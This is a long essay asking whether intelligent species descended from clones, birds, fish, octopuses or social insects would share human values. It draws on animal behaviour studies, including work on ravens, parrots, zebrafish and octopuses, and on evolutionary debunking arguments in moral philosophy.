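Human identical twins show that having the same genes does not make two people one person. Twins grow from a single fertilised egg and differ on average by only a handful of early mutations. Each has their own memories and feels only their own pain. Few people would think killing one twin mattered less because the other was still alive.

Identical twins tend to be unusually close. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger reported in 1999 that they cooperated more than fraternal twins in a game that rewarded betrayal. In Segal's research on bereavement, surviving identical twins also reported more intense grief than surviving fraternal twins. This is evidence against the idea that a death is easier to accept when a genetic copy survives. But identical twins are an imperfect model for a clonal species, because they are rare in humans and selection has had little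 opportunity to shape how they feel about each other. People also treat identical twins as a pair from birth, which could explain much of their closeness.

Copied minds would share memories as well as a design. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain and that its owners could copy at will. He argues that competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to be deleted for the group's aims, and compares the evolution of such groups to that of social insects and multicellular bodies. A group could save a worker at her most alert, run a copy for one short task, delete it and start again with a fresh one. Some copies might accept deletion because they agreed with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which another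 copy could provide. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country. Shulman expects copies to diverge with experience and suggests deleting them before their values change, much as a body limits mutation by starting again from one cell. However, his copies would begin with human values, so they show how copying might change a mammalian mind, not what a clonal ancestry would produce. Aphids do have a long history of cloning, but they share no memories.

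### Whether clones last long enough to become intelligent

Asexual females can multiply quickly because they don't produce sons, which make up about half of a sexual female's offspring. Yet most asexual animals belong to young lineages with many sexual relatives, which suggests that asexual lineages usually die out before they can diversify much. Biologists' two main explanations are harmful mutations and parasites.

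A sexual parent can have offspring with fewer harmful mutations than it carries, because each child receives only half of its genes. A strictly clonal parent passes on every mutation it has, and new ones arise in each generation. If the least damaged members of a clone all happen to die childless, only a rare mutation that reverses an earlier one can produce members with so few harmful mutations again. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

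In a standard model, the expected number of individuals with the fewest mutations is N × e^(−U/s), where N is the population size, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring and s is the fraction by which each one reduces reproduction. If U is 1 and s is 0.1, a population of 100,000 would have only about five such individuals, and bad luck could easily eliminate them. A population of a billion would have about 45,000. These values are only illustrative, but they suggest a problem for intelligent clones, because animals with large brains tend to have large bodies and small populations, which would make the ratchet turn faster.

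Parasites endanger clones because a strain that can infect one member can probably infect them all. In a New Zealand lake, Jukka Jokela, Mark Dybdahl and Curtis Lively followed a snail species that has both sexual and clonal forms. In 2009 they reported that the clones common at the start became more vulnerable to trematodes over the years and declined sharply, while the sexual snails remained much more stable. A clonal civilization living in crowded cities would face the same danger, at least until it had good medicine.

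Bdelloid rotifers seem to have avoided both problems. These microscopic freshwater animals have existed for tens of millions of years and diversified into hundreds of species, and nobody has confirmed a male. They can survive drying out completely, and Christopher Wilson and Paul Sherman showed in 2010 that drying can rid them of a deadly fungus and let the wind carry them to places without it. They also repair broken DNA well and have picked up many genes from bacteria, fungi and plants. Some genetic studies suggest that they also exchange genes with each other, so they may not be strictly clonal. A bdelloid also has only about a thousand cells, and its way of escaping parasites would not work for an animal large enough to have a complex brain.

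A mostly clonal lineage would last more easily if it had sex occasionally. An aphid lineage can produce many clonal generations over a summer and mate in the autumn, which reshuffles its genes before the next year. If an intelligent species evolved from animals like these, its members would probably live among many different clones, as the bamboo aphids do, and might need rules about promises and fair exchange after all.

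## What birds, fish and octopuses show about other routes to social feeling

Birds are a closer comparison with humans than ants, aphids or anemones are. They produce no milk, and their ancestors split from those of mammals more than 300 million years ago, but in many species two parents feed helpless young and stay together for years. Birds should lack comforting and generosity if these depend on mammalian descent, but at least some birds should have them if they depend on parental care.

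### Ravens after a fight

Fraser and Bugnyar (2010), in *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, studied 13 hand-reared ravens in an Austrian aviary over almost two years. They watched the loser for ten minutes after each of 152 fights, and again at the same time on a later day for comparison. They recorded when a bystander made friendly contact with the loser, such as by preening it or sitting close enough to touch. For the average raven, this contact came sooner after a fight than on the comparison day in 38 percent of cases and later in 15 percent. Bystanders were more likely to offer contact after a chase or a blow than after a bird had simply backed off.

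Comfort seems to explain this contact better than two alternatives. Among baboons, relatives of the attacker sometimes make peace on its behalf, but the ravens that made contact had closer relationships with the loser than with the winner. A bystander might also want to appease a loser who could turn on it next, but losers attacked bystanders no more often after a fight than at other times. Approaching a loser also carried some risk. In six of 64 cases another raven then attacked the comforter, and in five of those cases the attacker had won the original fight.

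The evidence is still weaker than that for prairie voles. Fraser and Bugnyar did not measure stress in either bird or record calls, so some losers may have called for company. Once they allowed for how much contact each pair had on ordinary days, only relatives stood out as comforters.

A more tightly controlled experiment on another member of the crow family found no comforting. In *Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation* (2021), researchers disturbed females on their eggs while their mates were away, so that the males could react only to the female's state and not to the threat itself. The males behaved differently when they returned, but they tended to visit less. Jackdaws pair for life and depend on their mates for nearly all their breeding success, so they are among the birds one would most expect to comfort each other.

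Fraser and Bugnyar cite a study in which Japanese macaque mothers showed no sign of distress after another monkey attacked their offspring, and did not try to comfort them. In this respect, a raven that preens its beaten sibling is more like a human than a macaque is, even though macaques nurse their young and are much more closely related to humans.

### Parrots that pass tokens

In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern tested whether parrots would help a neighbour get food. The birds had learned to trade metal tokens with a person for treats. The researchers gave one parrot ten tokens but blocked the hole through which it traded. Its neighbour had an open hole but no tokens. The Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food* (2020) reports that African grey parrots passed tokens through a gap in the wall, but not when the neighbour's hole was blocked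 too. The two birds then swapped roles. In The Conversation, the researchers explained that greys that had received a lot of help gave more in return.

Blue-headed macaws did not help in the same experiment. Both species form lasting pairs in which the male supports the female during breeding, so this kind of pairing cannot explain why only the greys helped.

Five years later, the two species ranked in the opposite order. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, gave four kinds of parrot a version of the task Burkart's team had used on primates. A bird landed on a perch, rather than pulling a handle, to tip a seesaw that brought food within reach of the others but not itself. The table shows how often each group delivered food in the last two of five sessions, and in a repeat several weeks later.

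| Species | Breeding | Token test | Seesaw test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African grey | Lasting pairs | Helped | 25.0% | 82.5% |
| Blue-headed macaw | Lasting pairs | Did not help | 94.3% | No repeat |
| Eclectus | Several males feed each female | Not included | 98.0% | 100% |
| Galah | Pairs share incubation, in colonies | Not included | 78.3% | 46.7% |

At first the greys delivered food in about nine trials out of ten. Their score then fell sharply but recovered in the repeat. They were also the least willing to share a feeding place, and Brucks and colleagues suspect that some birds kept others away from the apparatus. In the token test a wall separated the two birds, so neither could bully the other. With only one group per species, and scores that changed this much within a group, the ranking of the species means little. The two experiments do show that a parrot's generosity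 depends heavily on which other birds are present and what they can do to it.

The eclectus result fits Hrdy's argument about shared infant care, since eclectus males bring food to several females and the males did most of the landing. But two of the five eclectus had learned that landing on the perch made the trials in which they could feed themselves come sooner. Without those two birds, the group delivered food in about half of the trials instead of nearly all. Across the four species, only six of 32 parrots landed more often when food could reach another bird than in either control condition, when it could not.

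Crows and their relatives have also taken the seesaw test. Brucks and colleagues list scores of 98 percent for azure-winged magpies, 21 percent for ravens and 2 percent for rooks, and again the species with shared infant care gave more. This supports Hrdy with evidence from outside the primates, where the comparison rested almost entirely on marmosets and tamarins. However, the pattern may not hold in other tests. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* (2021) found that azure-winged magpies did not help in a token test, and describes an earlier choice experiment in which ravens were indifferent to whether a partner got food. If ravens comfort losers but don't care whether a companion eats, comforting and giving are separate tendencies in birds, as they seem to be in children.

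In a third study, described by the Max Planck Society, the greys kept working when a partner received a better reward for the same task or the same reward for less work. Many primates in similar experiments refuse to continue. Von Bayern suggests that parrots bonded for life gain or lose together, so it hardly matters which of them gets the better reward on a given day. An intelligent species with this history might judge fairness by what each couple receives, and find it odd to ask whether one spouse had received more than the other.

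### Descent or parental care

A species does not need mammalian ancestors to comfort its companions or to give them food unprompted. It is harder to say whether such a species needs ancestors that cared for their young, because nearly all birds care for theirs in some way. Cowbirds would make a better test because they live in flocks but lay their eggs in other species' nests, so they never feed their own chicks. But their more distant ancestors did raise young, and cowbirds could have inherited a tendency to comfort companions from them.

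*Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) argues that the crow and dog families have similar forms of empathy because social species in both evolved similar solutions independently. If so, an unrelated intelligent species could have evolved similar empathy too. But birds and mammals may instead have inherited part of this capacity from a common ancestor, which would make their similarity weaker evidence about what would evolve elsewhere. Fish can help distinguish these possibilities because their line split off before birds and mammals diverged.

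### Catching fear from other fish

Zebrafish live in shoals but do not care for their young. They scatter their eggs and sometimes eat them. When a zebrafish is injured, its skin releases a substance that makes other fish dart about and then freeze. Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, added this substance to a tank holding a shoal while another fish watched from a neighbouring tank. No water passed between the tanks, so the watcher could see the shoal react but could not smell the substance. Ordinary fish froze more when the shoal was alarmed, but fish that lacked the gene for the hormone oxytocin, or for either of its two receptors, did not. Injecting oxytocin restored the reaction in fish without the oxytocin gene.

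To check whether the watchers had merely copied the shoal's movements, the team showed fish two videos of the same individual, one calm and one in distress, and then replaced both with calm videos. Ordinary fish preferred staying near the side where they had seen distress, while mutants without working oxytocin signalling preferred the other side. Both kinds had turned equally towards the video of the distressed fish, so the mutants had not failed to look.

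In *Oxytocin regulation of social transmission of fear in zebrafish*, a manuscript version of the study, Akinrinade's team suggests that approaching a frightened fish might help it, since company calms zebrafish, but says this needs more evidence. The approaching fish might also have been looking for information about a danger, or have wanted company themselves. Feelings other than fear can spread too. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* (2025) describes an experiment in which zebrafish treated with an anti-anxiety drug made untreated fish in the same tank less anxious.

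An animal benefits from catching a companion's fear even if it cares nothing for the companion, because the same predator may threaten both. The zebrafish result is therefore compatible with a narrower version of the hypothesis that compassion grew out of parental care. In this version, sharing another's distress may be old and need no parenting, but wanting to relieve it may have come later, in lineages whose young would have died without care.

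### A hormone older than mammals

The family of hormones that includes oxytocin and vasopressin is also older than mammals. *Comparative and Evolutionary Physiology of Vasopressin/ Oxytocin-Type Neuropeptide Signaling in Invertebrates* (Odekunle and Elphick, 2020) traces it to the common ancestor of nearly all animals with a left and a right side. *Global map of oxytocin/vasopressin-like neuropeptide signalling in insects* (Liutkeviciute, Koehbach and colleagues, 2016) puts its origin about 600 million years ago, and *Discovery of Defense- and Neuropeptides in Social Ants by Genome-Mining* (2012) puts it between 640 and 760 million years ago. The first mammals lived a little over 200 million years ago. Oxytocin is a chain of nine amino acids, and one of the octopus's two versions matches the human one at six of the nine positions.

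An old molecule can acquire new uses, as oxytocin must have done when it began to release milk in mammals. In invertebrates, the known effects of related hormones mostly concern reproduction, feeding, and the balance of salt and water. In ants, for example, the hormone affects energy reserves and resistance to drying out. Churchland can therefore accept that oxytocin is ancient and still argue that mammals came to use it to attach mothers to infants. Her argument would be harder to defend if the brain circuits for social feeling were equally old. Akinrinade and colleagues found that catching fear from other fish changed activity in two areas of the zebrafish forebrain that correspond to areas involved in the same process in rodents. They take this as a sign that fish and mammals inherited the mechanism from a shared ancestor, although the two groups could also have recruited these areas separately.

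We can infer little about how social an animal is from whether it has the hormone. Honeybees have lost it, yet their workers feed thousands of larvae. Octopuses have two versions and mostly avoid one another. Even in zebrafish its effects vary, and *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit* (2022) cites evidence that disabling an oxytocin receptor can enhance social development. The biologist Hans Hofmann told the Associated Press (2023) that oxytocin is less a love hormone than a thermostat that determines what is socially important in a given situation. On that view, we could not tell from a similar hormone whether an alien was affectionate, frightened or alert.

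### Clever animals with little company

Octopuses are molluscs, like snails, and their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. They solve puzzles, open jars and recognise individual neighbours, but most species live alone, some eat each other, and many live for only a year or two. Social life does not seem to have driven the evolution of their intelligence. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) compared species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish and found that those living in groups had no larger brains than the others, and if anything slightly smaller ones.

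In most octopus species, the mother guards and cleans her eggs, stops eating, and dies at around the time they hatch. The hatchlings leave without learning anything from her. In 2014 Bruce Robison and colleagues reported a deep-sea octopus that brooded a single clutch for 53 months. This care depends on a pair of glands near the eyes. When Jerome Wodinsky removed them from brooding females in the 1970s, the mothers abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived longer. So extreme parental sacrifice can evolve in an animal that never lives with its hatched young, and it need not lead to any wider sympathy.

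In *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, Edsinger and Dölen (2018) looked for a hidden capacity for sociability in octopuses by giving them MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people feel warmly towards others. Each octopus could move between three chambers, one containing a second octopus in a perforated container and one containing an object. After taking the drug, the animals spent more time near the other octopus and touched its container with the undersides of their bodies. They concluded that the drug acts on a system for social behaviour that octopuses share with humans. Dölen thinks that octopuses normally suspend their hostility only to mate.

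The main experiment used four octopuses. Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019), in a commentary with the same title, point out that it had no group that received a placebo between the two trials. Three of the four animals had already met the same caged male, so they may have grown bolder because he had never hurt them. The researchers also reused those three animals' data from an earlier experiment as the measurement before the drug, without reporting that they had done so. Octopuses also explore food and toys with their undersides, so this kind of touch is not specifically social. Dölen herself called the results preliminary, according to Neuroscience News' *Octopuses Given Ecstasy Reveal Genetic Link to Evolution of Social Behaviors*. Even a larger experiment with the same outcome might show only that the drug makes octopuses less afraid.

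### Hunting with fish

Octopuses' behavior with partners of other species is better documented. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024), Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues dived for about 120 hours in the Red Sea and filmed 13 hunts, each by a single day octopus and several kinds of fish. They reconstructed every animal's path in three dimensions to see who followed whom. Goatfish ranged ahead and found places where prey might be hiding. The octopus determined whether and when the group moved, since the fish usually turned back if it stayed put. Its arms could flush out prey that the fish could not reach.

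The octopus also appeared to benefit. When it hunted alone, it pounced nearly eight times in 100 seconds, spreading its web over rocks and coral for under five seconds each time. With blue goatfish it pounced only two or three times, but for almost 14 seconds. Sampaio and colleagues could not see what it caught, so to find out what a longer pounce meant, they placed artificial structures near octopuses. The octopuses pounced for longer on structures containing food than on empty ones.

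Octopuses sometimes punched the fish with an arm to drive them away. They mostly hit blacktip groupers, which wait for prey to appear and contribute little to the search. The octopuses punched less often when blue goatfish were present and when the group was covering more ground. Sampaio and colleagues interpret the punches as a way of controlling partners that do not contribute. This looks something like punishing free riders, but an octopus could produce the same pattern by hitting whichever fish stayed nearby and got in its way. The octopuses also did not step in for a fish that another fish had wronged, as people often do for strangers.

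### What might replace loyalty and fairness

Humans stand by old friends who have become useless to them, and most think badly of those who don't. A solitary hunter gains little from such loyalty, because it has no group to return to and no long-term partner to depend on. An octopus that hunts with goatfish needs only to notice which companions are useful at the time. Its intelligent descendants might keep agreements carefully while they benefited from them, and see nothing shameful in ending them afterwards. They might think a human foolish for staying with a failing ally.

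They could still have something close to fairness. Two hunters who expect to meet again can both do better by dividing the catch than by fighting over it, whether or not they like each other. The resulting rules might resemble human rules about contracts and property, and might include a strong rule against entering someone else's den. But these rules would give no reason to share with anyone who had nothing to offer and could do no harm. Humans often help such people out of compassion, and a species without compassion would need some other reason to do so.

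The attitude of octopus descendants to children is especially hard to guess. An octopus can lay tens of thousands of eggs and dies caring for them, though nearly all the offspring die young. Its descendants might think it noble to die for one's eggs but have no particular feeling for any child that hatched, unlike Yudkowsky's aliens, who loved the young they ate. This assumes that they kept their ancestors' family life, which may not have been possible. A species that hands down knowledge would need adults who outlived their children's infancy, and those adults would have had the chance to become attached to their children.

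### Arms, colonies and the single will

The octopus also gives us reason to question the assumption that one body has one will. About two-thirds of its roughly 500 million nerve cells are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the nerve connection between an arm and the brain and found that the arm could still extend normally when stimulated. The arms can also avoid tangling with each other without the brain. Nir Nesher and colleagues reported in 2014 that freshly amputated arms would grip almost anything except octopus skin, apparently because a chemical in the skin stops the suckers from attaching.

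The octopus's brain can still direct its arms, though. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed in 2011 that octopuses can learn to guide a single arm through a transparent maze to food that they can see but the arm can't smell. An octopus seems to set the goal centrally and leave much of the movement to the arm. Human bodies work this way to a lesser degree, since the spinal cord handles much of the detail of walking. Local control of movement therefore doesn't by itself show that a limb has desires of its own.

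Siphonophores make it even harder to say what counts as an individual. The best known is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a single jellyfish but is a colony of connected bodies called zooids. All of them bud from one fertilised egg. Some catch food, some digest it, and others reproduce. Each zooid corresponds to a whole free-living animal in related species, but it cannot survive for long alone. In *Nanomia*, another siphonophore, young zooids near the front steer while older, larger ones behind them supply most of the thrust. A biologist can call the colony one individual because it develops from a single egg and moves as a unit, or many because its parts evolved from free-living animals.

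Intelligent beings built like this would have trouble with some human institutions. If two parts of a body could reason separately and disagree, it would be unclear which of them had made a promise, or whether it was just to punish the whole body for what one part did. Such beings might need rules for making decisions within a body, as humans do within a family or a company.

We could learn little about what a species wanted from its body plan. An octopus's arms share one stomach and one chance to reproduce, so selection doesn't favor conflict between them, and the same is true of a siphonophore's zooids. Whether the animal as a whole is kind or ruthless towards others depends on how it lives with them. The man o' war and reef-building corals are both colonies of cloned bodies, but the man o' war drifts on the open sea and kills fish, while the corals stay in place and get much of their food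 from algae in their tissues. Neither has a brain, so neither can show what a mind spread across many bodies would care about.

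## Whether civilization and reflection would change inherited values

A species that could debate its way of life, unlike ants, parrots or octopuses, would have gathered knowledge over many generations, and it might have had to become more like humans in the process. Its thinkers might also have examined the values they inherited and rejected some of them. Both possibilities weaken any forecast of its values based on ancestry.

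### One route to civilization or several

If civilization can evolve only through a mammalian kind of society, then all civilizations might be roughly human, and one could derive a universal ethics by studying them. Wilson raised this possibility but doubted it, without giving reasons. Even if he was wrong, mammalian societies can differ widely. Lions and bonobos have mammalian societies, and so did both Boehm's egalitarian foragers and the slave-owning foragers of northwest America.

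The philosopher Rachell Powell argues in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) that evolution has produced intelligence several times and might well do so elsewhere. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she gave social insects, octopuses and dolphins as examples. Cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves the inventions of the last, seems much rarer. Powell thinks humans had language, imitation and close cooperation for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years before their technology began to improve quickly. She infers that the change depended on many separate accidents. For example, our ancestors came to walk upright because it was efficient, which freed their hands for fine work, but they made little use of this for millions of years.

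We cannot tell from one success which of those accidents were necessary. Powell warns against a "bundling fallacy", the assumption that traits found together in one lineage will occur together everywhere. Wilson's hypothesis may rest on this assumption. Humans nurse their young, have two sexes, compete for rank and have a civilization, but nobody has shown that a civilization needs nursing or rank.

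The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum expects more uniformity. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), he argues that natural selection would work on other planets much as it does here, and that a species with advanced technology would probably be social and have a language. Hive insects are already social, so his argument gives more reason to doubt a civilization of octopuses than one of termites.

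### What science would require

According to *Beyond social learning*, cumulative culture needs accurate transmission, flexible minds and frequent contact between learners. Science would probably also need a long education, cooperation beyond the family and some tolerance of disagreement.

Hive insects have plenty of contact with one another, and some teach. Nigel Franks and Tom Richardson reported in 2006 that rock ants lead nestmates to food one at a time and wait when the follower falls behind, although the leader could get there much faster alone. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box by giving them a temporary extra reward for the first step. Some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from the trained ones, though no bee had worked it out alone. Learning something one could not have invented is an important part of cumulative culture,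 but the bees did not improve the method.

Honeybee workers live too briefly for a long education, but hive life does not require short lives, since naked mole-rats can live for more than 30 years. Cooperation can also extend beyond close relatives. Argentine ants from nests many kilometres apart can accept one another as nestmates because they smell similar. They still attack ants that smell different, so their intelligent descendants would need another way to deal with foreign colonies before they could trade knowledge with them.

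A united hive could still produce the disagreement that science needs, because animals with the same interests can have different information. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, scouts that have found different cavities dance to advertise their own finds. A bee that follows a dance usually inspects the site herself before she dances for it. Scouts also butt dancers for rival sites, which makes those dancers more likely to stop. The hive's treatment of unusual members might endanger its science more than shared interests would. Clonal raider ants kill nestmates that lay eggs at the wrong time, and descendants that did the same to nestmates with unusual ideas would invent very little.

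Human history suggests that a society can allow disagreement in science without allowing much of it elsewhere. Soviet physicists argued about physics and did work that won Nobel Prizes, although the same government suppressed genetics in 1948 in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories, and Soviet biology suffered for years. A hive civilization might likewise let workers dispute a theory of gravity without letting them question their caste.

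A colony could also become too united to argue. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in 1995 how independent organisms have occasionally merged into larger ones, as single cells did when they formed the first animals. Such a merger requires conflict between the parts to almost disappear. If a colony merged so completely that only the whole could think, it would be one mind rather than a society, and its critics would have to come from other colonies.

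Solitary animals have fewer chances to learn from one another. Adult orangutans spend most of their time alone, but the young stay with their mothers for about eight years, and populations differ in learned habits such as tool use. In 2003 Carel van Schaik and colleagues reported that orangutans had more of these habits where they had more contact with one another. A mostly solitary species with long-lived mothers could therefore have a culture, but adults would have to meet more often for knowledge to build up quickly.

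These requirements make some human values more likely in any technological species. Workers that took years to train would be worth protecting, and large projects depend on participants keeping their word. But a species could meet the requirements without romantic love, sexual modesty or any belief that its members have equal standing.

### How far norms can depart from motives

In one sense, hive insects may already have norms. Powell looks for social norms in other species by asking what norms do for a group, not what thoughts lie behind them. She defines them as rules of conduct that keep a group cooperating, and thinks social insects are a better example than chimpanzees. Powerful chimpanzees coerce weaker ones, but in insect colonies ordinary workers enforce the rules against everyone, as when honeybees eat one another's eggs. Humans, as Powell emphasises, can also step back from their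 norms, criticise them and change them. Ants can't, but intelligent ants presumably could, and the rules about who may breed would be obvious candidates for change.

Wilson thought such changes had limits. "The genes hold culture on a leash," he wrote. If a custom led people to kill themselves or have no children, any inherited tendency to resist the custom would spread. He believed that genes constrained eating and sexual behaviour more tightly than dress, religious ritual and art.

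The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, show that culture can lead people far from their inherited drives, even the sex drive. They had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America because they attracted converts and took in orphans, but only a handful remain today. A custom that stops its followers from having children can survive as long as it keeps finding new followers. Among intelligent termites, celibacy would matter little for workers, whose relatives would do the breeding, but much more for a queen, because the colony depends on her for offspring.

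Wilson also predicted that attachment to family would keep undermining egalitarian communes. The history of Israel's kibbutzim, collective settlements founded on equality, fits this prediction fairly well. On most kibbutzim, children once slept in communal houses away from their parents, but the practice had almost disappeared by the end of the 1990s, partly because many mothers disliked it. Financial trouble and changing politics also transformed the kibbutzim, so inherited attachment is not the only explanation. Intelligent descendants of honeybees, whose nurse bees raise the young together, might find communal houses natural and consider parents who kept a child at home possessive.

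Norms can also change motives if they last long enough. Wilson estimated that under moderate selection, one gene could mostly replace another in as few as ten generations, or two to three hundred years in humans, although complex new behaviour would take hundreds or thousands of generations. If a hive civilization let all its workers breed, those with the strongest desire to have young would leave the most descendants. Over time the species might lose the motives that had made most of its members content not to breed.

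Wilson even imagined a species that passed on huge amounts of information through culture but could not change any of it without further genetic evolution. Its ancestry would be an excellent guide to its norms. But a species that could not revise what it had learned would probably never develop science, so this kind of culture is least likely in the species whose values after reflection we want to predict.

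### Whether reflection can escape its starting point

Natural selection may have distorted human values. Street considers the objection that reason could correct the distortion, and replies that people have no independent standard for doing so. They must test each value against others that selection has also influenced, which she compares to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

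She is arguing against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. A realist could answer that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that humans might have evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast. If he was right, intelligent termites might have evolved to recognise the same truths, and their values should resemble ours. Street thinks it is simpler to say that returning favours helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not there were any moral truths. By the same reasoning, termites would have evolved whatever tendencies helped termites do the same.

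A termite philosopher could still change her mind a great deal. Suppose she believes that workers should die for the colony whenever it gains by their death, that similar cases deserve similar treatment, and that a queen should never have to die for the colony. If she then comes to think that an old queen who no longer lays eggs is similar to a worker in every way that matters, her beliefs conflict. She can resolve the conflict by asking more of old queens or less of workers, and either choice would be consistent. If her inherited devotion to the colony is strong, she will probably ask more of queens. A human with the same three beliefs might be more inclined to spare the workers.

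Street's argument gives a reason to expect that humans and termites would not fully agree, but no way to predict which values the termites would settle on. Two termites might resolve the same inconsistency in their values differently because they were raised differently or had heard different arguments.

Wilson described a similar circle, in which humans must choose among their inherited motives by using standards that are themselves inherited motives. Genetic engineering would not break the circle, because people would use the same standards to decide what to change. He also predicted that a society that opposed its inherited motives for long would become dissatisfied and unstable. Powell is more hopeful about humans. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), she and Allen Buchanan discuss changes such as the abolition of slavery, which extended moral concern far beyond the group. She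 told Carroll that such gains depend on education and material surpluses, and that people easily become hostile to outsiders again when they believe resources are scarce. A termite civilization's treatment of foreign colonies might likewise depend as much on its food supply as on its moral reasoning.

### What an impartial termite would be impartial between

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) argues that reason can take people beyond their evolved preferences. It starts from a conflict that Sidgwick could not resolve, between pursuing one's own good and pursuing the good of all. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that a moral belief deserves more trust if it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers agree with it, and if evolution or some other process unrelated to truth does not easily explain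 it. Evolution easily explains why people think they have reason to put themselves first. It does not seem to explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, because equal concern for strangers would not have helped our ancestors to reproduce. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not impartial benevolence.

An intelligent termite might get a different result from the same test. Evolution would explain why she cared about her nestmates as much as herself, so she would have to distrust impartiality within the colony. If workers in her lineage had been sterile, evolution would less easily explain a belief that her own life mattered apart from its use to others. Egoism might then pass the test, and she would face Sidgwick's conflict again. Equal concern for every colony, including enemies of her own, would pass in both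 species. This is the argument's best reason to expect humans and termites to converge.

Critics doubt that the argument succeeds even for humans. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, argues that an evolutionary case strong enough to discredit partiality would also force people to give up the belief that suffering is bad. That belief has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that minded pain avoided injury. Without that belief, an impartial person would have much less idea of what to promote. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking too. Crisp (2025), in a later article with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, compares the stability of utilitarian reasons with the vulnerability of egoism, but recommends a more sceptical approach.

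Even if the argument succeeds, an impartial agent must still decide which things have a good that counts. Suppose termites have enough spare food during a famine to save either a whole colony of 1,000 or 5,000 workers in a colony of a million that will survive either way. A termite who was impartial between individuals would save the 5,000 workers, while one who was impartial between colonies would save the smaller colony.

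Humans sometimes count groups equally too. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. But people usually defend this arrangement by what it does for human beings, whereas an intelligent termite might think that colonies matter in themselves. Reason could lead both species to value impartiality, but they could still disagree about whom to feed if humans applied it to individuals and termites applied it to colonies.

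### Why disagreement has to be brute

Mogensen asks whether learning about our evolution should make us doubt our moral beliefs. He argues that it should if species with different histories would have disagreed with us, but only some disagreements would matter. Intelligent termites might have rules about who must feed a nestmate after she sheds her skin. Humans have no opinion about this, so the termites' rules would differ from ours without contradicting them. Mogensen's argument therefore needs species whose moral beliefs contradict ours and would still do so after both sides corrected their mistakes of fact and reasoning.

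Brute disagreements need not be permanent. Mogensen allows that someone may later find a new consideration that settles the matter, and says that people often find one by thinking carefully. His claim is about what different species would find obvious when they began to reason, so it is a weaker forecast of their considered values than it may sound. Some of their disagreements might end centuries later.

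He argues that moral judgements usually come from quick emotional reactions, and that people often reason afterwards to justify what they already feel. Chimpanzees have some similar emotional tendencies, so he thinks both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Distantly related species would bring different emotions to their judgements. His account is plausible for everyday judgements, but less so for those of philosophers, who sometimes accept conclusions they dislike.

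Mogensen also argues that a species' norms are suited to its own conflicts, but that people apply their norms beyond those conflicts. The aversion to incest between siblings probably evolved because their children are at risk of being unhealthy, but many people condemn it even if the couple uses several forms of contraception. They also want wrongdoers to suffer even when punishment would do no good. If termites felt as strongly about workers who had young, they might condemn human parents, even though the parents' children threatened no colony. Mogensen quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who expected an alien species with genetics like those of ants to find our ideas of individuality and privacy "curious at best, and probably incomprehensible".

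The rest of the evidence comes from disagreements among humans. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. Hopi children caught birds, tied them with string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. In a game called chicken pull, riders tried to pull a buried chicken out of the ground, then tore it apart as they fought over it. Brandt expected to find that the Hopi believed animals felt less pain, but they were more inclined than white Americans to see animals as similar to people. One young man who enjoyed chicken pull told him that animals felt as much pain as humans. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic attitudes to cruelty.

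Mogensen's other example is the Mayan villagers who judged harmful acts no worse than harmful failures to act. They still thought someone who acted was more responsible for causing the harm, so a different belief about causes can't explain their judgement.

Both studies make brute disagreement more credible, but neither shows that ancestry produces it. The Hopi, the Mayans and white Americans all descend from the same apes. If there is brute disagreement among them, the most likely reason is their cultures, and culture might also matter more than ancestry in other intelligent species. Mogensen infers that more distant relatives would disagree even more, because human societies occupy only a small part of the range of animal social life. This inference is reasonable if social life is what matters, but hive insects with schools and cities might no longer live much like their ancestors.

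### If culture did most of the work

Arnon Levy and Yair Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, doubt that natural selection explains much of what humans believe about right and wrong. Attitudes to slavery, the position of women and the rights of gay people have changed enormously within centuries or even decades, too fast for genetic evolution. They think Street may have chosen examples that suit her case, such as helping one's family and returning favours, which have obvious reproductive advantages. Opposing racism and protecting future generations have no such obvious advantage. Some beliefs that would presumably lead to more children, such as that contraception is wrong, are far from universal.

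Models of selection explain behaviour but not beliefs. Levy and Levy find few detailed values that all societies share. Nearly every society forbids incest, but societies disagree about which relatives are forbidden. Nearly all restrict violence, but some have permitted it against outsiders, women or disabled people.

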